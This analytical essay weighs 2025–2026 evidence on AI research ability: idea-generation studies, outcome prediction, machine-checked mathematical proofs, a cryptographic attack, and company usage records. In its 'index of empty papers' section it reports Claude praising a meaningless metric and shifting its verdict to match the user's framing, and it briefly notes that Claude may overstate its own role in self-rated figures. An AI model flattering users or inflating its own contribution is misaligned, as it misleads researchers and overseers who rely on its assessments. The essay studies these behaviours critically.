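In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote research ideas or rated ideas without knowing which came from a model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The raters found its ideas more novel than the experts' and expected them to work better.

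Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had people try the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea without revealing its source. The AI had generated 24 of the ideas, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and experts had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the results on a scale from 1 to 10:

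| Rating | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four ratings, but their scores fell significantly more and ended up lower on all four.

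The evidence is solid that the AI ideas lost their initial advantage, but it is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. If all 181 reviews are treated as independent, the human ideas' lead is statistically significant on everything in the table except novelty. But the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent, because a failed experiment lowers all of them. When each project's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the final differences is significant.

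Poor execution doesn't seem to explain it. Reviewers judged the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. People working on AI ideas spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, but were slightly more familiar with their topics.

The rules may have hurt weak ideas more than ordinary research would. Participants could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. A researcher who sees a method failing would normally change it, so the study measured the ideas as written rather than what a good researcher could have developed from them.

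The ratings experts gave the ideas before execution mostly correlated only weakly with the ratings after execution, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. So people who choose among a model's ideas by how exciting they look can't count on choosing well.

### Newer evidence on research ideas

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and no published study seems to repeat the whole experiment with 2026 models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from six models with human papers and finds that the models' proposals score 11 points lower overall. The gap in execution ratings was 8 points when people had pursued a similar idea and 15 when they hadn't. This comparison favours people, because researchers usually drop or revise their failures before they publish.

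Four of the six models may have seen the 2026 papers in training, but they reproduced fewer of the human ideas than the two older models did. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings, so overlap with human ideas doesn't show that a model's ideas are good.

The gap in *IdeaTaste* was smallest in automated research, the newest area, and largest in machine learning systems and code generation. The tacit-knowledge theory predicts the reverse, since experts in a new area have written down the least. Automated research was also the smallest area, though, so its size may matter more than its age.

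Models might choose better ideas if they could test them first. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes newer work by Si and colleagues, who built software that automatically runs experiments on how to train language models. Using feedback from these experiments to search for ideas beat the baseline methods. When the researchers instead used the results as rewards in training, the model's ideas became less varied. The first result suggests that experiments can make up for poor judgement about ideas in fields where they can be run quickly, but not where each one takes a year.

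### Predicting the results of experiments

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing ideas from AI papers had done better in experiments. Standard models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. On NLP ideas, this system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

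The experts did about as well as chance, which agrees with the weak correlations in the study of executed ideas. The trained system's advantage also fits the checkability theory well, because thousands of published comparisons can be used to check some choices between experiments. These comparisons cover only ideas that somebody tried and published, and they don't show whether a better idea was missing from the pair. The system's success rate was 64%, so it was still wrong about one time in three.

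Language models without special training beat neuroscientists at telling real study results from altered ones. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took summaries of recent neuroscience studies and made a second version of each with altered results. Models picked the real version 81.4% of the time on average, and neuroscientists 63.4%. The researchers counted the version whose words a model rated more probable as its choice, rather than asking it for a reasoned verdict.

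Choosing the real result from two candidates is easier than predicting one from scratch. But the two versions had nearly the same style and differed in what they claimed about the brain, so the models' statistics about text contained information about neuroscience. In this test, the models used those statistics to identify the real result more accurately than the experts did.

### Verdicts on news sources

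That result is relevant to a common argument that models can't really judge anything. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), by Loru and colleagues, tested how models assess the reliability of 7,715 English-language news sites, half of which the rating company NewsGuard classed as reliable and half as unreliable. The researchers gave models the headlines and descriptions from each site's homepage, without a definition of reliability or any examples, and asked for a verdict and an explanation.

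A NewsGuard label is an independent record, but it is still a human judgement, so agreement with it is weaker evidence of external validity than a correct forecast is.

In the headline experiment, six models often agreed with 50 people but gave reasons based on wording. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, concluded in his Scientific American article that models rely on correlations where people use judgement, and that they can't check their output against the world or represent truth.

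The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. A verdict is valid if it is true of the source, however anyone reached it. A bank clerk who recognises forged notes by touch may be right nearly every time and unable to explain how. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, and people often make up their reasons afterwards too.

Forecasting is also a problem for the argument. The wording of a question about next month's election doesn't reveal who will win, yet AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals, partly by searching for recent news and revising their estimates. A model given only a homepage can't do that. Quattrociocchi's description fits models without tools much better than it fits these systems.

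But his worry about wording is justified in one important case. Suppose that 90% of unreliable sites use lurid headlines and only 10% of reliable ones do. In a sample with equal numbers of both, a model that classified sites only by whether their headlines were lurid would be right 90% of the time, but wrong about every unreliable site with sober headlines. If half of the lurid unreliable sites switched to sober headlines, the model's accuracy would fall to 67.5%, although the sites would be no more truthful.

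Some unreliable sources already look respectable. Collins and Thorne describe a group of scientists who reject relativity and run journals that look like regular ones to outsiders. Gravitational-wave physicists dismissed a well-written fringe paper largely because of facts that weren't in it.

A fair test of models would use many sources like these, along with truthful but badly written ones, and compare verdicts with and without web access. Style and reliability usually go together on ordinary news sites, so a high score there can't show how a model would do on such sources.

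## Case reports from mathematics and science

A case report describes a single piece of work, such as one proof or one faulty table. It can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. If a laboratory tried 1,000 open problems and solved ten, it could publish ten impressive proofs, and readers who never heard about the other 990 might think its model could solve almost anything.

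In October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706 significant ones. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Quanta Magazine's figure was 377, most of them from a single prompt. Neither number is a success rate, which also depends on how many problems OpenAI tried. Reports of failures don't give a failure rate either, since people tend to write about a model's mistakes when they are striking.

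### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given point can differ from its expected value.

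On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language for machine-checked proofs, without an ordinary paper. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

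*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. By far the hardest concerns running totals over the primes and their powers, with the expected growth subtracted. Alpöge and Claude showed that a combination of these totals stays below a certain height across some very long stretches of numbers. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would push the combination over that height somewhere in those stretches, so there can be no such zero. The zeros other than the negative even numbers come in pairs that mirror each other around 1/2, so none of them can have a real part below 1/2 either.

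By his own account, Alpöge chose the direction. He had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work toward combining them in the corresponding case of the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The later parts depend on a branch of number theory in which he says he has little mastery. In the one example he gives of Claude's contribution, Claude suggested repeating a construction called a theta lift √*X* times for a sum of length *X*, or 1,000 times for a sum over a million numbers. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

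*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists dated steps from October 6 to November 16. They begin with one of OpenAI's results, which Alpöge recognised as an older argument with an ingredient missing. So a person saw what a result produced by AI was good for.

Other mathematicians can check the proof, but Alpöge's account is the only evidence of who did what. He works for the company that makes the model, and he had Claude compile the timeline.

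### How much the guidance mattered

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have solved the Riemann hypothesis alone. A failed attempt in August supports him. A member of Anthropic's staff had challenged an unreleased research version of Claude to try the problem, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that it was no closer to a solution than a week before. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the later attempt succeeded, but he also had OpenAI's October result to build on, and possibly a better model.

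Claude's failed attempt still raised the proportion of zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Chandra and colleagues had found that current agents are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one of equal interest, but this result is at least one exception. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), took it as a sign that AI can do interesting research beyond the specific problems people give it.

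Other results needed much less guidance. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports that in July 2026 someone told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to spend at least eight hours on the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. The model produced a proof after one hour. The same month, Anthropic's Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture on its own.

The person steering the work also doesn't have to be an expert. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, Abramov (2026), a programmer who calls himself a "math noob", describes asking Claude to pick an open problem about surreal numbers, a number system invented by John Conway. After a month of work in his free time, he had a Lean proof of a conjecture that Conway had posed 50 years earlier. These cases show that hard, open problems don't always require a brilliant mathematician to steer the model, though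 Marcus may be right about the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the computer checks established

The day after Alpöge's announcement, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

| Question | What could have gone wrong | How they ruled it out |
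|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | A faulty definition could make the theorem trivial | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | The files could be incomplete or contain errors | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It could prove a different theorem under the same name | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
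| Is the proof valid? | It could exploit a bug in Lean | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

The short formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1, where the zeta function is undefined, because Lean assigns every function a value everywhere.

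Several mathematicians also published their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets an author add axioms, so a "proof" that assumed the Riemann hypothesis would compile without errors. One of the checkers timed out on 5 of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the time limit. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result on the University of Waterloo's computers.

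Both of them ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude only operated the checkers, which anyone with a big enough computer can run without it, so the checks weren't circular. The fastest checker took less than four minutes on Sutherland's machine. This is a clear example of Wei's point that some tasks are far easier to verify than to do.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

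Even so, mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that working through an ordinary paper line by line should give a reader a deep understanding of why the result is true. He hasn't yet done that for this proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' models. It reduces the central inequality to 13 statements but doesn't fully prove any of them.

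Alpöge had also produced a written version with Claude. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided that posting it would be inappropriate. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. Any reader of a proof in advanced number theory already knows this, so including it is a wrong priority, like Fable 5.1's overcrowded chart. Lean's check does not penalize obvious statements, so it would not have discouraged this one.

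### Two open problems in optimization

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems about linear programming. In a typical linear program, a factory must choose how much of each product to make to earn the most from limited labour and materials. Each limit rules out some plans, and the remaining plans form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and, usually, many dimensions. If a best plan exists, one can be found at a corner. The classic *simplex method* moves along the edges from corner to corner until it can't improve the result.

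OpenAI's model found a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming, which means the bound on its arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Algorithms guaranteed to solve any linear program efficiently have existed since 1979, but their bounds also grow with the number of digits in the data.

It also disproved the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, which held that the number of edges in the shortest path between any two corners of a polyhedron grows no faster than some fixed power of the polyhedron's size. Sophie Huiberts, a linear programming researcher, called these the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Lean accepted the disproof.

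The two results are closely related. The simplex method can't reach a corner in fewer steps than the shortest path takes, so if some corners have no short path between them, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the method fast in every case. An algorithm that is always fast therefore can't just walk along the polyhedron's edges.

Only a proof can confirm the new algorithm's guarantee, because the guarantee covers every possible linear program and running the algorithm on examples tests only some of them. But an algorithm with a better guarantee can be slower on the problems people really have, so an airline would have to time the new one against its present software before deciding whether to schedule its crews with it.

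### An attack on a signature scheme

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computation.

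Each extra bit of cryptographic strength doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack, so their decision is good evidence that the attack works.

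The case also shows that two years without a successful attack had established little. Carlsmith's reader made a similar point about reviews that find no flaws.

### Records from a known technique

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. This one has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, which is another solution whose coordinates are fractions. Repeating such constructions gives infinitely many. Some curves need several independent starting points to produce all their solutions of this kind, and the number needed is the curve's *rank*, which is 1 for this curve.

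Curves of high rank are very hard to find. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. A computer can easily check such a record by putting the 32 points into the equation and calculating a number that is nonzero only if the points are independent. The record is "at least" 32 because the curve might have more independent points that nobody has found.

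The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quotes Álvaro Lozano-Robledo's complaint that someone had to reverse engineer Claude's examples to discover that they drew on work by Elkies and joint work by Elkies and Klagsbrun. A missing credit doesn't affect whether the points fit the equation, but it can make a result look more original than it is. Anyone who uses such cases as evidence of new insights needs to know what the model started from.

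### Deep Research in 2025

The previous year's reports of failure concern much easier work. When OpenAI released Deep Research, its web research agent, two people examined its output on subjects they knew well.

In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes asking Deep Research to collect published measurements of antibodies against a COVID variant after vaccination and put them in a file with standard columns. His group's paper from the year before had a dataset with hundreds of these measurements, which would have been an obvious place to start. Deep Research returned a table that he called underwhelming. The long summary that came with it was better, and acceptable as an overview of a few papers.

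Evans, in *The Deep Research problem*, looked at a sample report on OpenAI's own product page. It contained a table of how many people use iPhones and Android phones in various countries. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, checked the figures for Japan:

| Source | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 69% | 31% |
| Kantar, whose figures Statista republished | 36% | 63% |
| A survey by a Japanese regulator | about 47% | about 53% |

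Deep Research's report cited Statista and Statcounter. Statista's figures were nearly the reverse of the report's, and Statcounter hadn't shown 69% for more than a year.

Evans found that Deep Research made mistakes in both shallow and deep work. It miscopied a number from a source, which is a shallow task. It also used poor sources such as Statcounter, which measures web traffic and so overcounts iPhones, because their owners use their phones more. And it never settled whether "adoption" meant phones sold, phones in use or something else. A program could catch the copying error by comparing the table with the cited page, but that check wouldn't show that Statcounter was a poor choice.

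OpenAI had chosen this report to advertise the product, so Evans can't be accused of hunting for an unusually bad one.

He argued that raising the accuracy of such a table from 85% to 91% would not help, because he would still have to check every number, and that only an error-free table would change this. That standard is too strict, since tables made by people also contain errors, but the improvement would have to be very large. If each of 20 figures has an independent 91% chance of being right, the whole table is right only 15% of the time. At 99.9% per figure, it is right 98% of the time, and most people would be content to spot-check it.

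Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either test with a 2026 model. Queen and Zou found that most failures of basic ability have disappeared, so current models would probably copy the numbers correctly. It is less clear whether they would choose better sources.

### An index of empty papers

A case from spring 2026 involves a question that a model should have challenged. *Coherent, plausible, and wrong* is by a researcher who works with data about scientific publications. As an April Fool's joke, the researcher asked Claude for help designing an index that would measure how vacuous a research article is. Claude immediately proposed a weighted sum of six components:

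vacuity = *w*₁ × (score 1) + *w*₂ × (score 2) + … + *w*₆ × (score 6)

One score counted buzzwords, and another penalised any paper about AI, nanomedicine or blockchain. The plan for validating the index included comparing it with experts' ratings. The researcher then said that titles and abstracts might be hard to obtain. Claude added a component, although it now had less data to work with, and described the new version as harder to game.

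The index has no construct validity, although its formula and plan look like those of a real one. "Vacuity" could mean recycled ideas, weak evidence or inflated language, and a paper can have any of these without the others, so adding them up doesn't measure a single quality. Suppose one paper scores 9 for buzzwords and 1 for weak evidence, and another scores 1 and 9. With equal weights, they get the same vacuity score, and an editor can't tell from the index which one needs better prose and which needs better data.

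The researcher then showed the framework to Claude in new sessions:

| What the researcher asked | Claude's verdict |
|---|---|
| A neutral request to evaluate it | Interesting and well structured |
| A colleague dismissed it, but I might publish it | Quite rigorous |
| Is it bullshit? | Weakly related signals, combined arbitrarily |
| Is this the right question at all? Identify any problems before planning | "Vacuity" is too vague. Measure two things separately |

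These answers came from a Sonnet model. A stronger Opus model mixed praise with criticism even when the request was neutral. The fourth answer was the most useful and shows that Claude could find the flaw when asked to look for one. Similarly, in Collins and Thorne's apocalypse puzzle, models had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it.

But the experiment doesn't show that Claude was judging the index. Two of the prompts invited criticism, and a model that agrees with whatever the user implies would have given much the same answers. To rule this out, the researcher would have to ask Claude the same questions about a *sound* index. If Claude also called that one arbitrary when asked whether it was bullshit, its verdict wouldn't be evidence against either index. The researcher also ran each version in only one session, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

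Stating a theorem about vacuity in Lean requires defining vacuity first. This requirement would have exposed the gap but not closed it, because Lean would accept the weighted sum as a definition even if the number were meaningless.

### The three properties in each case

| Case | Difficult for a skilled person? | Cheap, trustworthy check? | Depends on facts outside the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes: proof checkers | No |
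| Strongly polynomial algorithm | Yes | Yes, once the proof is in a formal language | No |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Yes | Yes: a proof checker | No |
| Attack on HAWK | Yes | Mostly: experts can follow the attack and try it on small keys | No |
| Rank records | Yes | Yes: test the points | No |
| Antibody data | No, but it is slow | No: someone has to search the papers | Yes |
| Smartphone shares | No, but it is slow | Only for copying errors | Yes |
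| Vacuity index | Somewhat | No: people would have to agree on what vacuity is | Yes |

Every success was on a harder task than any of the failures, so difficulty can't be what limits models. The successes also refute the claim that models can't do original work. The rank records wouldn't refute it on their own, since they came from a known technique, but experts had spent two years looking for a weakness in HAWK and more than 150 years looking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

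They are also a serious problem for Lunt's theory that models can hardly ever find new insights. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Williams, said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Marcus objected that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof. But he wrote this two days after its release, and Alpöge had already described what he considered new ideas. A defender of Lunt could still credit the insight to Alpöge, but that defence doesn't work for the Jacobian conjecture.

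In the table, the check and the absence of outside facts always occur together, so we can't tell which of them the successes depended on. The models also differ. Two of the three failures date from early 2025, and the successes are all from the second half of 2026.

### Two readings of the successes

Marcus attributes the success to formal checking. Alpöge and Claude could rely on Lean and on more than two million lines of formal mathematics in Mathlib, but medicine and business have nothing comparable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same premise. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Williams says models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

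On the other reading, the successes show that models can judge what is promising, at least in mathematics. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but most valid steps don't help prove the theorem. Choosing which of countless true statements are worth proving on the way to the Riemann hypothesis takes judgement, because no given rule settles it. When Claude suggested a chain of √*X* theta lifts, no checker could yet have confirmed that the idea would work.

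All of this is compatible with the checkability theory. Training rewards a whole attempt, including the choice of approach, so a model that picks better approaches gets more proofs accepted and earns more reward. It may have learned good judgement because its results were easy to check. The two readings then differ only on whether that judgement carries over to fields where results come slowly or are ambiguous.

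Historical comparisons don't help much with this. Marcus likens the proof to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but turned out to have little use beyond chess. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests it could be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to AlphaGo's surprising move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Both comparisons come from games, where the rules determine who has won.

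A single forecast offers weak evidence that the judgement doesn't carry over automatically. According to Mowshowitz, Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was not to wonder whether someone was asking because a proof had already been found. People did badly too. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in 2035, and Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

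A task that has no easy check but also needs no outside facts, such as finding the gap in a long informal argument, would better separate the two readings. One arose on the day of Alpöge's announcement, when Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

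This is some evidence against the idea that checkability sets the limit, but finding problems was probably easy, because Masullo had said that the draft was far from ready. It would be much harder to judge correctly that a long proof is sound when it might contain one subtle error.

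## Records of AI use in companies and research

People write case reports about work that seems worth reporting. Company records also cover ordinary work, because software can log every request an employee makes to an AI tool. But these records rarely include a comparison group. A team that used more AI this year and finished more projects may also have hired people or picked easier projects. The most detailed records come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the tools.

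METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which all participants tried to make the same model-training script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot on a single task whose result anyone can check by timing the script. Because both groups used AI, the experiment doesn't measure how much faster either was than people working without it.

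### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete the research tasks the company's staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

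OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains that an AI agent classified these tasks as successes or failures, and that the company left out those with an uncertain outcome. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the agent can classify 60 of them, 30 as successes. The published success rate would be 50%, but if only 10 of the other 40 tasks succeeded, the true rate would be 40%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common where success is a matter of judgement, so this method is likely to leave out a lot of deep work. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, which may have made this problem larger or smaller.

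OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the doubling isn't a clean measure of progress. If agents' success rates stayed at 80% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 19% to 51% would still raise the overall rate from 23% to 46%. A shift to easier tasks probably isn't the main explanation, because the company had found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before.

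OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of tasks that take several hours, but the ratios in Naam's analysis imply that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Some of the failures may be on tasks that were impossible. Benchmark tasks normally have a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be.

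### Monitoring training and serving models

Success also varied by type of work. For the period from August 1 to October 18, OpenAI reported a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users.

The distinction between shallow and deep work only loosely predicts this order. Monitoring is fairly shallow because it mostly means comparing existing logs with known signs of trouble, such as a sudden jump in the error rate. Someone still has to judge whether an unfamiliar fluctuation matters. Serving code has to run on particular machines under real traffic, so its success depends on facts outside the text.

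The checkability theory seems to predict the opposite order. Anyone can run serving code and time it, but it is hard to confirm that a monitor has missed nothing. A defender of the theory could reply that code may work on one test machine and fail when millions of people use it, and that testing at that scale is expensive. Serving code may also be harder to write.

The 79% may be less impressive than it looks, depending on how OpenAI counted. If 79 of every 100 checks were of healthy runs, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 79% of the time and never catch a problem.

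OpenAI's records contain little direct evidence about the deepest work. For the September report, the company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Very little of the text was high-level planning. That share somewhat understates the role of planning, since a decision to drop an experiment takes one sentence while a program takes thousands of words. But if researchers rarely ask agents what to work on, the success rates can't show how good the agents' answers would be.

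Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

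Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. The choice was hypothetical, so this is better evidence of enthusiasm than of the agents' value.

### Code and research at Anthropic

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Headlines about an essay Anthropic published on the subject in June gave different figures, with 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and over 90% in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. These figures don't measure Claude's share of the whole work, which also includes deciding what to build and whether the result is good enough.

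Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI says that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and that the estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If the repair would have taken a person three hours and the engineer's decision took five minutes, Claude did 97% of the work by time, even though the engineer made the final decision.

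Claude produced some of the ratings behind the 26% figure, which would be inflated if Claude overstates its own role. But a constant bias couldn't easily turn a flat trend into a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the evidence that the share grew is stronger than the evidence that it reached 26%.

One of Anthropic's internal experiments comes closer to measuring deep work. The company compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude "matched" the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, a clear improvement on a task where the simple version of the distinction predicts failure. However, "matched" could mean that Claude made the same choice, in which case a better idea would have lowered its score. It could also mean that Claude's choice was at least as good, which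 someone had to judge, perhaps without trying both options.

### How much faster is the research?

Infobae also reports that each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. However, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast.

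METR reached a similar figure in an outside assessment in November. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most benchmark tasks are also clearly defined, so progress on messier work may be slower.

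Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a forum comment, objects that OpenAI's data suggest otherwise, because code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

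The objection is reasonable but not decisive. Experiments need computing power, which agents can't produce by writing code, so the number of experiments may level off however good the agents are. Agents could also help researchers choose better experiments and learn more from the same number of them, but counting experiments wouldn't detect this.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 customer sessions in Claude Code. In a typical session, the person made most of the planning decisions, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

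This division resembles the one between deep and shallow work, but it is only weak evidence of what Claude can do. Someone who wants a program to track their own invoices will decide what the program should do even if Claude has excellent judgement. Choosing how to do something can also take judgement, as when an agent picks a design that other people will have to maintain.

Scientists delegate some of the deeper work too. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. But scientists exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. Those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

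Scientists asked ChatGPT for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request required more expertise. This could be because ChatGPT's answers to those requests were worse, or because the scientists took more care with them. All three researchers who did the study have ties to OpenAI. The messages also don't show whether the ideas worked.

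### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
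|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
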